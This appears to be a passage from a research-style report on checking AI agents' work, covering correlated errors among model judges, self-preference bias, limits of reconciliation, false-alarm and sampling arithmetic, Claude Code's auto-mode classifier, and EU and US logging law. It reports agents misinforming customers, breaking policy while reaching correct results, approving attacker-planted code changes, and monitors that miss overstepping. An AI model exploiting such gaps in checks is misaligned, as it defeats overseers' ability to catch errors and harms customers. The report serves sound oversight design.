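*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

At a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.56, about 6% of divergences get past both checks. This assumes that the correlation is the same for finding divergences as for grading answers, which nobody has shown. Still, it suggests that a team that hires three different AI companies to check one another's work could miss well over the 1% it might expect.

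Adding more models has the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Better ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 "errors" may be reasonable readings.

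Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between their errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared errors, because individual error rates also matter. For example, two independent checks that each miss 20% will both miss 4%, while two checks that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, will both miss 2.6%.

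A checker may make the same errors as the agent it checks even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a separate kind of judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid that model's known weakness of reading text too literally. The study could not identify the cause, which may be shared training or unwritten conventions in the grading rules that could mislead any judge.

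All these tests involve judgements about text. Comparing a list of approved payments with a bank record is a simpler task, and models may make fewer errors on it. The correlations are most relevant where a checker has to judge something, such as whether a message stayed within the user's instructions.

### Whether models favour their own output

An agent that checks its own work could also be lenient toward it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with requirements that a program can verify, such as using no commas or passing a software test. Some of the models acting as judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a requirement if they had written it. GPT-5 had the largest gap, on programming tasks. It gave the right verdict on 97% of tests overall, but was about 20 times as likely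 to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own. On the simpler writing requirements, the difference was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. Using a panel of five models as judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Much of a model's apparent preference for its own work may come from difficulty with the task rather than favouritism. A model that writes faulty code because it misunderstands the problem will probably misunderstand it again when it reviews the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

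Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, and the data are consistent with no difference. But they shared a strong preference for model-written text, whichever model wrote it. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models in that experiment are now old, and preferring a product description is very different from failing to notice a wrong payment.

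A model may pass its own error because it favours its own work or because it doesn't understand the problem. The error gets through either way, but the cause affects the remedy, because hiding the author's name would help only with favouritism.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against letting an agent review its work in the same conversation. Ten models rated actions such as code changes, either in a new conversation or right after taking the action. Many rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was part of their own earlier output. In one test, a model's ratings ranked a working code change above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, 92% when it rated the change in its next turn, and 89% when it did so in the same turn. In another, models were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed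 an attacker's planted instructions when the change was part of their own earlier output. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so where the work appears in the conversation seems to matter more than whether the model is told it wrote it.

### Remedies and their limits

Starting a new conversation for the check takes little effort and should be the minimum. The checker should receive the approval and the observed result, but not the agent's explanation of what it did, as in the system by Yang and colleagues. A new conversation removes shared context, but the checker is still the same model and may interpret "the March invoice" the same way.

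Checking with a different model helps catch errors peculiar to one model or company. The results above suggest that the benefit is likely to be modest, especially if both models are among the most capable. A team can measure it by giving both models the same set of known errors and counting how many both miss, which can't be worked out from each model's accuracy alone.

For itemised changes, comparison code is better than any model because it gives the same answer every time and a persuasive note from the agent can't influence it. The code can still contain mistakes, and any errors in its inputs will affect the result. A program that ignores currency, for instance, would match a payment of 500 euros to an approval for 500 dollars on every run. If the agent also wrote the program, it is again checking its own work. Someone other than the agent should therefore test the code on planted mismatches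 and control changes to it. Deciding whether a recommendation is sensible or a message reveals too much still requires a model or a person.

Backend records keep recording separate from acting only if the agent can't edit them or turn off the recording. In practice, this means giving the agent credentials that can make a payment but can't change the payment history, and sending that history somewhere the agent can't write.

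The permission needs a human owner who has authority over the task and can be asked later what they approved. The owner can use knowledge that no model was given, such as a phone call with the supplier. But approval and action are only weakly separated if the owner sees just the agent's summary, because any misunderstanding by the agent then affects the approval too. Yan's study found that people also approve things they shouldn't, so asking the owner to confirm every step doesn't replace an itemised permission.

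Surprise checks catch some of what regular checks miss. An auditor picks a few finished runs at random and examines them with evidence the normal check doesn't use, for example by asking the supplier what it received. With agents, the benefit comes from the different evidence and the random choice, which keeps the review from always covering the same easy cases. Checking one run in 20 will usually miss a single wrong payment, but it has a good chance of finding a fault that recurs in hundreds of runs.

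Mandatory vacations work in a related way. While a bookkeeper is away, someone else does the job and may notice discrepancies. Organisations in ACFE's survey that had job rotation or mandatory vacations lost a median of $65,000 per fraud, against $128,000 for those without, and detected the fraud in 8 months instead of 12. These differences have the same weaknesses as ACFE's other figures on controls. The equivalent for agents is to have a different model and harness redo a sample of tasks from the original requests, on a copy of the data, and then compare the results. Disagreements would point to errors, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, for the reasons above.

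### When combining roles is reasonable

Separate checks cost money and slow the work down. Suppose an agent sorts support tickets and sends one in 100 to the wrong team, and moving each of those costs $20 of staff time. The errors then cost an average of 20 cents per ticket, so a separate check that costs 50 cents per ticket would lose money even if it caught every error. If the agent instead made payments of $5,000 and lost one in 100 for good, the errors would cost an average of $50 per payment, and the same check would be well worth it. Combining roles therefore makes sense when the work is easy to reverse and someone will soon notice an error, as a team would if it received the wrong ticket. It makes much less sense for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

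The need for speed can also justify letting one agent approve, act and check. An agent that restarts a failing server may have to act before anyone else can approve. The operator can let the agent decide within fixed limits, such as one restart per hour on a named list of servers, and have someone review the server's own records the next day.

Small organisations have the same difficulty with people. An office with one bookkeeper can't give four jobs to four employees, so the owner compensates by reading the bank statement before the bookkeeper sees it, signing large payments, or bringing in an outside accountant from time to time. Many don't do enough of this. Among the fraud victims in ACFE's survey, businesses with fewer than 100 employees were much less likely than larger ones to have such checks:

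| Check | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| External audit of financial statements | 51% | 91% |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% |

Every organisation in the table had suffered a fraud, so the percentages may not hold for small businesses in general.

A one-person business that uses an agent can copy the bookkeeper's arrangement. If it can take only one role away from the agent, record-keeping is probably the best choice. With a reliable record, the owner can redo a faulty check months later and compare a questionable approval with what they remember asking for. Neither works if the record is false. The owner could let the agent approve and make payments up to $200, have the bank refuse anything larger, and receive the bank's weekly statement in an email account the agent can't access.

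## What matched records fail to show

A weekly bank statement can expose a payment that nobody approved. It is much less useful if the owner approved the wrong payment, or if the agent caused harm without moving any money. In those cases the approved and actual outcomes match, so finding the harm requires a different check.

### Permissions that were wrong from the start

A kickback is a secret payment from a supplier to the employee who gives it business. Suppose chairs normally sell for $80, and a buyer agrees to pay $100 each if the supplier privately returns $10 per chair. The buyer orders 100 chairs at $100, all 100 arrive, and the supplier bills $10,000. A three-way match compares the invoiced price with the price on the order, and both are $100. The employer has overpaid by $2,000, which the buyer and the supplier split. The receiving clerk may be honest, because the receipt can be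 accurate. To find the overcharge, someone has to compare the order price with one the buyer didn't choose, such as another supplier's quote.

ACFE classes kickbacks as corruption, which means misusing one's influence in a business transaction for personal benefit and against one's duty to the employer. Corruption occurred in 45% of the cases in ACFE's 2026 report. It occurred in 83% of the 117 cases committed by purchasing staff, compared with 66% of those committed by executives and 35% of those committed by accounting staff.

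These percentages don't measure how many frauds a match would miss. Corruption also includes conflicts of interest and extortion, and the survey gives no separate figure for kickbacks. About four in five corruption cases also involved theft or misuse of assets, which may have left a mismatch in the records. Only 8% of all cases involved corruption alone. Even so, companies use three-way matching in purchasing, and most of the known frauds by purchasing staff included corruption, which matching is poorly suited to find.

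An agent can get a bad approval by leaving out information. Suppose it asks a manager to approve "renewal of the design software, $4,000" but doesn't mention that the new contract lasts three years instead of one. The manager agrees, the agent renews the contract for $4,000, and the result matches the approval. An approval can also be wrong by mistake. A traveller who wants to drop one hotel night writes "cancel Friday", the software turns this into a list that cancels the whole booking, and the traveller confirms it without reading closely. Bad permissions also let two attacks get past TraceGrant, because the system had authorised the payments to the attacker's account.

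In the first case, showing the manager the contract as well as the agent's summary would help. In the second, a reviewer could compare the approval with the original message and ask the traveller what they meant.

A forged approval is easier to catch because software can verify who issued it, as EffectMatch does. That check doesn't help when an authorized person approves the wrong action.

### Reading, copying and talking

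A comparison of changes can't detect when an agent only reads data. Suppose an agent has permission to update one employee's address, but it also opens the company's salary file and copies the contents into its working memory. The address changes as approved, and the salary file stays the same. Metere excludes this kind of data theft from the log comparison described earlier, and warns that even if the comparison detects its four failure modes perfectly, it may not detect anything else.

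A log of reads could expose the copying, provided the approval also lists what the agent may read. Surapani and colleagues treat reads, like writes, as actions that need authorization. Agents usually read far more than they write, so listing permitted folders or tables is more practical than listing individual records.

Even a complete log of reads can fail to reveal a leak. An agent that is allowed to read salaries and to email a manager can describe the salaries in an email in its own words. The read and the email are both permitted, and a program that searches outgoing mail for copied text would probably miss the leak.

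The observation boundary may also exclude what an agent tells people. In the business tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, the comparison covers business data but not the conversation with the customer. An agent could cancel the phone case from the earlier example, refund the correct 35, tell the customer to expect 53, and still receive the verdict "exact".

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents reach the right result while breaking rules or misinforming the customer. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, four times per task, and had GPT-5 review each full transcript. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of task. The airline results show what kinds of violation these were:

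| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with a violation | 27% | 38% | 78% |
| *Share of the violations:* | | | |
| Action against policy | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| False statement about policy or data | 35% | 65% | 55% |
| Statement inconsistent with the agent's actions | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Misread wish or unanswered question | 11% | 2% | 6% |

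For all three models, most violations concerned what the agent said or understood rather than forbidden actions. Mistral-Large-3, for example, invented flight details and made arithmetic errors in messages to customers about refunds. Comparing database changes can't reveal these errors, but a reviewer can find them by checking the transcript against the policy and the data the agent retrieved.

The researchers read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They didn't do the same for the unflagged runs, so the number of violations GPT-5 missed is unknown. The count also gives the same weight to a minor misstatement as to a forbidden refund. Newer models may do better.

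### The right result by forbidden means

Suppose an airline requires its AI agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking. The agent skips this step and moves the flight to the date the customer wanted. The final booking is what the airline would have approved, so comparing the two reveals no discrepancy. But the agent might make the same change for a stranger who knows the booking number.

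A record of the agent's steps would reveal a broken rule if the rule is clear enough for a program to test. The program could confirm that an identity check came before the change, or that the agent used its own credentials and not a colleague's. It would have more trouble deciding whether the agent pressured the customer into accepting a worse flight. Cao and colleagues also note that a written policy leaves out norms that experienced staff follow but have never stated.

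A correct result can also be an accident. In some τ-bench runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out. The unchanged database counted as a success. If a real customer had stayed in the conversation, the agent might have carried out the action.

### Harm spread over many actions

Actions that are harmless on their own can do damage together. Suppose an agent may publish average salaries for a team but not any individual's pay. In March it reports that ten people earn an average of $60,000. One person leaves, and in April it reports that the other nine earn an average of $58,000. If nobody else's pay changed, anyone with both reports can work out what the departed colleague earned:

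10 × $60,000 − 9 × $58,000 = $78,000

Each report matches its approval, but the two together cause harm. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, identify limits on combined actions and enforcement while an agent is running as the two main unresolved gaps. A running total across approvals is a good start for limiting payments. Limiting what information is disclosed is harder because a reviewer has to know what earlier reports revealed and who received them.

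Differences small enough to pass each check can add up. Suppose an office accepts invoices within 1% of the order price, and a supplier adds $79 to each of 500 invoices for $8,000 orders. Every invoice is within the $80 tolerance, but the office overpays by $39,500. An agent that rounds every refund up would cause the same kind of loss.

Adding up the differences for each supplier, with overcharges as positive numbers and undercharges as negative ones, would reveal this. Honest errors tend to cancel. If they average zero and have a standard deviation of $40, the total for 500 independent invoices has a standard deviation of

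$40 × √500 ≈ $894

Without fraud, the total would therefore usually fall within about $1,800 of zero, so $39,500 would stand out. A supplier's faulty price list could produce the same pattern, so the total is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud.

An agent can also make and reverse a change between two checks. Suppose it makes a folder of customer records public at one o'clock and private again at two. Snapshots of the folder's settings at noon and midnight are identical, although anyone could have copied the files during that hour. An extra snapshot at a random time of day would catch a one-hour exposure only about one time in 24, so a log of every change is much better.

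### Poor quality behind a correct count

A supplier can deliver 100 chairs whose legs come loose after a month. The receiving clerk counts the chairs and looks for damage but can't see that the glue is weak, so the order, receipt and invoice match.

When an approval lists exact values, matching an agent's work against them can catch some errors that a count would miss. For other work, nobody can list the right values beforehand. If a shop asks an agent to write 200 product descriptions, the approval can't contain the finished text. A count confirms only that 200 descriptions exist, so someone who knows the products has to read some of them to check their accuracy. Returned goods may later reveal errors that the reader missed.

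### Which gaps better records would close

Better records would help with most of these cases, though not equally.

| Case | What would help the comparison | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or copying | A log of reads and a list of permitted ones | Leaks reworded in permitted messages |
| Messages outside the boundary | Transcripts and sent mail | Whether a statement misleads |
| Forbidden means | The order of steps and the credentials used | Rules that nobody wrote down |
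| Harmful combinations | Totals and histories across approvals | Combinations that nobody foresaw |
| Differences within tolerance | A running total for each supplier or agent | Very little |
| Changes made and reversed | A log of every write | Very little |
| Poor quality | Expected values, where they exist | Work that needs judgement |
| Kickback or mistaken approval | Nothing | The whole problem |

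Missed reversals and small differences are the easiest gaps to fix, since many systems already store the necessary data. Keeping logs of reads and conversations takes more work and creates a new risk, because the logs may contain salaries or customers' private details.

Improving the record of the result can't solve the problem in the last row. Two purchases can have identical paperwork, each for 100 chairs at $100, even though $100 is a fair price in one and includes a kickback in the other. Both have the same approved outcome A and the same realized outcome E, so a program that compares only A with E must return the same verdict for both, however complete E is. Telling them apart requires information from outside the records.

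The office would do well to add market prices as another record, but that new standard can also be wrong. In bid rigging, suppliers agree in advance who will win an order, and the others submit high quotes. If they quote $110 and $115, the $100 chairs look like a bargain. An independent standard makes the fraud harder to arrange, but somebody still has to judge whether that standard is sound.

### Whether a match looks like proof of good conduct

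The objection that reconciliation was never meant to judge permissions is largely right. GAO describes it as a way to check whether staff recorded transactions correctly, and EffectMatch takes the approved outcome as given. A kickback is a failure of the approval. If a matching program also judged prices, its queue of exceptions would mix simple errors with matters of opinion.

People who rely on a match between records may not know how little it covers. If the software displays a green tick and the word "verified", a manager may conclude that the agent behaved well and drop the checks that could have shown otherwise.

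No study seems to have directly tested whether users make this mistake. Shi and DiFranzo argue that being able to see an agent's actions can take the place of holding someone accountable, but they studied documents, not users. They cite earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Users might accept a match result for a similar reason, though it is not a recommendation.

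Benchmark scores suggest that an agent can reach the correct end state while breaking rules along the way. On the retail tasks, τ-bench's ordinary score, which rewards a correct end state, puts Mistral-Large-3 ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 68% of runs successful compared with 61%. When Cao and colleagues excluded runs with violations, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%. A company that chose between the two on the ordinary score would pick the model that succeeded less often without violations.

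Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show three groups the same run, in which an agent reaches the right result after misinforming a customer. One group would see "verified", another would see "the changes match the approval; nobody has checked the messages", and the third would see no notice. The researchers would then count how many people in each group read the conversation before accepting the work. Until someone runs such a test, the longer wording is an easy precaution.

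### What other checks add

Evidence of a kickback often comes from tips by people who never handle the paperwork, such as a losing bidder or a colleague who knows that the buyer and the supplier holiday together. Examiners in ACFE's survey reported an unusually close association with a vendor or customer in 29% of corruption cases, compared with 17% of all cases. Many such friendships are innocent, so a tip should prompt a check of the prices rather than an accusation.

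It is less clear how to get more tips. ACFE's survey gives little reason to think that fraud awareness training doubles the number. ACFE compares the 71% of employee tipsters who had received training with the 29% who had not, and reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. But 67% of the victim organisations offered the training, so about two-thirds of the tips would have come from those organisations even if it had no effect.

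A surprise audit can examine the approval as well as the result. An auditor could ask another supplier to quote for the same chairs, or phone the manager who approved the software renewal and ask how long they thought the contract would last. Rechecking the same three documents would only confirm that they match.

A review of purposes checks whether a permission still makes sense. Suppose a company lets an agent order 20 chairs whenever fewer than ten are in storage. The company then moves most staff to home working and starts giving them chairs from storage to take home. The agent keeps reordering, and every order matches the rule, even though the company meant the rule to keep the office furnished. Someone who didn't write the rule should periodically ask what it is for and whether anyone still wants the result. The same person can review several permissions together, which is probably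 the best chance of spotting a combination like the two salary reports.

Complaints matter most when the person harmed isn't the one who gave the permission. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The customer who asked for the cancellation may be satisfied and the records may match, but the other passenger has no flight. That passenger needs to know what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Of the 63 public sources in their study, only one clearly described how to challenge an agent's action, and only two clearly described how to recover from one.

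An operator should therefore notify everyone whom a change affects, not just the people who receive the agent's messages or payments. Staff should not close a complaint just because the records match, since the complaint may be about the permission. Complaints also depend on people noticing the harm. The passenger will find out by the time they reach the airport, but the colleague whose salary became public may never learn of it.

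## Sizing the review work and measuring the checks' own error rate

Every exception takes somebody's time, even when the agent's work was fine. Before relying on a check, an operator needs to know how many exceptions it will raise, how many of those will be real divergences, and how many divergences it will miss.

### Rare divergences and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 diverges from its approval, making 20 divergences and 199,980 correct actions. A check finds 95% of the divergences but also raises an exception for 0.5% of the correct actions. The last column shows the same check with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

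| Per day | 0.5% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real divergences flagged | 19 | 19 |
| Correct actions flagged | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of exceptions that are real | 1.9% | 49% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 85 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The first version passes 99.5% of correct actions, yet about 98% of its exceptions are false because correct actions are so much more common. Reviewing them would take about eleven people working full time. Raising the detection rate to 100% would find one more divergence a day, while cutting the false alarms would save more than 80 hours. The general relation is

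share of exceptions that are real = *b* × *t* ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the share of actions that diverge, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The result depends heavily on *b*, which is usually much higher in tests than in ordinary work. For example, *b* was 19.2% in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. At that level, about 98% of the exceptions raised by the check with 0.5% false alarms would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a company where divergence is so much rarer that only 1.9% of the same check's exceptions would be correct.

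EffectMatch rejected none of its 618 clean runs on business tasks, but that is too few runs to plan staffing from. Counting each of the 206 tasks once, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 2,900 false exceptions a day for this company. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent clean runs.

A program that compares two lists perfectly can still flag correct work, because the ledger may arrive late or the approval may be out of date. A crash between saving the result and saving the verdict can also hold up a correct result, as it did in all 90 runs that Zhang and colleagues stopped at that point. If one in every thousand of 200,000 daily actions crashed this way, that would add 200 exceptions a day even if every result were correct.

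### What a wider tolerance costs

Suppose most of the company's false alarms come from rounding after currency conversion. Accepting small differences would remove many of them, but some real errors would pass too. The numbers might look like this:

| Tolerance | Real divergences flagged, out of 20 | False exceptions | Share of exceptions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
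| $1 | 17 | 200 | 7.8% |
| $10 | 12 | 20 | 38% |

The $10 tolerance makes the queue manageable but misses eight divergences a day. If those are refunds off by $4, reviewing them would cost more than the errors. But a $5 payment to an unknown account could be a thief's test before a larger payment, so the tolerance should apply only to the amount, after the recipient has matched exactly.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, provides a real example of this trade-off. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides whether an action can run without asking the user. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, gives Anthropic's results for the first stage of the classifier and for the full system:

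| | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |

At the company with 200,000 actions, these rates would mean about 17,000 false alarms a day from the first stage and 800 from the full system. The full system would also miss about two more of the 20 divergences. Most operators would probably accept two more misses in return for so many fewer false alarms, unless the missed divergences were likely to be large payments. The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier also judges actions before they run, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well comparing results would work.

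### How much a random sample can find

Code can compare every itemised change because each comparison takes only milliseconds. People have to choose which messages and recommendations to check, since they can't read them all.

Suppose reviewers check a random 1% of the company's actions, or 2,000 a day. Each of the 20 divergences has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

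1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The reviewers would find nothing on about four days out of five. They would need to check about 14% of actions, or 28,000, to have a 95% chance of including at least one divergence in a single day. They could instead keep checking 1% each day. If the same fault causes 20 errors every day, the chance of sampling at least one reaches 63% after five days and 95% after fifteen.

If *n* random checks find no divergences, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For one day's 2,000 checks, that upper limit is 0.15%, or 300 divergences among 200,000 actions. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean checks.

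This limit assumes that reviewers select conversations at random and recognise every divergence they look at. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If they choose short conversations because those are quicker to read, they learn mainly about short ones.

In a simple random sample, a $20 refund is as likely to be reviewed as a $20,000 payment. When money is the main risk, it makes more sense to set the chance of review in proportion to the amount. Suppose the agents move $10 million a day and reviewers have time for 500 payments. Dividing $10 million by 500 gives $20,000, so each payment's chance of review is its amount divided by $20,000. Any payment of $20,000 or more is always reviewed, a $5,000 payment has a 25% chance, and a $200 refund has a 1% chance.

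The amounts should come from the bank or payment service, because otherwise an agent that recorded $20,000 as $200 would make that payment less likely to be reviewed. The bank's list won't include payments that were approved but never made, so reviewers also need a sample from the approvals. Deletions and messages to outsiders may have no dollar value but can do lasting damage. An operator could check all of the rare ones and a fixed share of the rest.

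### Planting divergences

An operator can measure how often its check catches divergences by planting some, as researchers do. If the check flags 95 out of 100 planted divergences, its detection rate for similar faults is probably between 89% and 98%.

A planted fault should enter where a real one would. To simulate a missing refund, the tester could stop a payment to a test account after approval, then see whether an exception appears. Adding a fake exception directly to the review queue tests only the reviewer. Both tests are useful, but their results should stay separate because their failures need different repairs. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted. Someone else must keep a list so the test can't cause real losses and nobody later mistakes a planted error for a real one.

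A check's miss rate can vary widely with the kind of fault. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of the real cases of overstepping, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on tasks such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The test varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, or 81%.

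Those figures also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the last tier of review. A test that fed every case straight to that tier would have left out those misses and overstated the detection rate. In the actual test, a model did most of the labelling and people checked its work, so some labels may be wrong. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 17% and 81%.

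### Estimating the total from two methods

Planting faults can't reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. Comparing the results of two methods that search the same work for real divergences can help. Suppose that in one month a reconciliation finds 30 divergences, calls to customers and suppliers find 24, and 18 are on both lists.

The calls found 18 of the 30 that reconciliation found, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all divergences, their 24 finds imply a total of 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. In general,

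estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

For this month that is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The two methods together found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so about four remain unseen:

| | Found by calls | Missed by calls |
|---|---|---|
| Found by reconciliation | 18 | 12 |
| Missed by reconciliation | 6 | about 4 |

Reconciliation therefore found an estimated 75% of the total (30 ÷ 40). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard approximation puts the total between 36 and about 45.

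The calculation assumes that a divergence found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If neither method can find some of the divergences, that assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose the agents also sent 20 wrong messages to people who were neither customers nor suppliers, through a system that the reconciliation doesn't cover. Neither method could find them, so all three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 40. The true total would be 60, with 24 unseen, and reconciliation would have found 50% of the divergences instead of 75%.

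A milder version of the same problem arises because both methods tend to find large errors and miss small ones. Two checks prone to failing for the same reason are therefore a poor choice for this calculation, as are repeated searches of the same records, such as Anthropic's transcript scans.

The estimate can also be too high. If one method mostly covers payments and the other mostly covers emails, they will find few of the same divergences even if each is thorough. With an overlap of six, the same counts of 30 and 24 would give an estimated total of 120. False alarms also raise the estimate because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Reviewers should therefore confirm each divergence before counting it, and both methods should cover the same actions.

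### Who closes the exceptions, and how fast

Flagging a real divergence does no good if the reviewer then approves it. If the company's check flags 19 of the 20 divergences, reviewers who recognise 90% of those will catch about 17, while reviewers who recognise 10% will catch about two.

Evidence from Claude Code suggests the lower figure is possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled test, Anthropic put a dangerous command among the routine prompts in 1,053 testers' sessions. Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that 143 testers (13.6%) caught it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50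 or more prompts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. The decline fits that explanation, although people who reach 50 prompts may also differ from those who don't. But fatigue can't be the main problem, since people missed about five commands in six even early in a session. Many may not have understood the command or expected anything to be wrong. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Reviewers of exceptions should do better because they know that two records disagree and can see where.

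Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This is some reason to ask people for fewer, larger decisions, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating human attention just before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. Of the 63 public sources they examined, only six clearly showed where an agent's work stops for review.

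The first sign of slow reviews is a backlog. If 1,019 exceptions arrive each day and staff close 900, the queue grows by 119 a day. After 30 days it holds 3,570, and a new exception waits about four days. A fault that causes 20 errors a day would cause another 80 during that wait.

Staff can also clear the backlog by approving each exception within 30 seconds, so a shrinking queue may be a bad sign. The approval rate won't reveal this, because when only 1.9% of exceptions are real, a careful reviewer approves about 98% and a careless one approves 100%. The median review time per exception is more informative, especially if it falls as the queue grows. Planting real exceptions in the queue is better still, because a careless reviewer will approve them.

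Managers shouldn't judge the person who closes an exception by how quickly the agent finishes. As evidence of human oversight, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looks for a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers a review, where difficult cases go, and a record of what happened. It says an organisational chart is no evidence of oversight. The record should distinguish false alarms from real divergences that somebody decided to accept. If both close as "approved", nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate later.

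How quickly a monitor must raise an alert depends on how soon the harm spreads. AiNews reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rates the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and alerts named safety and security teams to possible problems. That pace is reasonable for code that colleagues can still reverse, but too slow for a payment. The time to the first alert is also a poor guide to the time to a decision, as in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

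### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents for these logs, such as the start and end of each use and who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must themselves monitor its operation, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

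Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), both articles apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation exempts systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance for high-risk systems, and that standard covers quality management, not logging.

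Neither article requires anyone to compare the logs with an independent record. An organisation could choose to monitor by reconciliation, but it could also store six months of logs and check none of them against the results. If the refund agent from the earlier example counted as high-risk, its log could meet the storage rule while showing a refund to order 103 that never happened.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of technical events alone do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share the work. It proposes recording changes of authority, points of human oversight and who made the final decision. Regulators don't have to adopt this reading of the law, but such records would show a reviewer what the agent was permitted to do as well as what it did.

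EU financial law already goes further by requiring investment firms that trade by algorithm to reconcile their own electronic logs with information from trading venues, brokers and other outside parties. *Algorithmic trading* (2017), guidance from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that this should reveal discrepancies early and show how much money the firm really has at risk. Under the chapter of the rules titled *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must also act when a post-trade control raises an alarm, if necessary by shutting down the algorithm. A similar rule for AI agents would need little new legal language, though many agents' effects involve no outside party as well organised as a stock exchange.

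US law on companies' financial reports has required a form of reconciliation since long before AI agents existed. Under *15 USC 78m*, as published by OpenJurist, internal accounting controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, that the company compares recorded assets with existing ones "at reasonable intervals", and that it acts on any differences. These controls cover an agent's invoice payments but might not cover a misleading email to a customer, because the email doesn't change any recorded asset.

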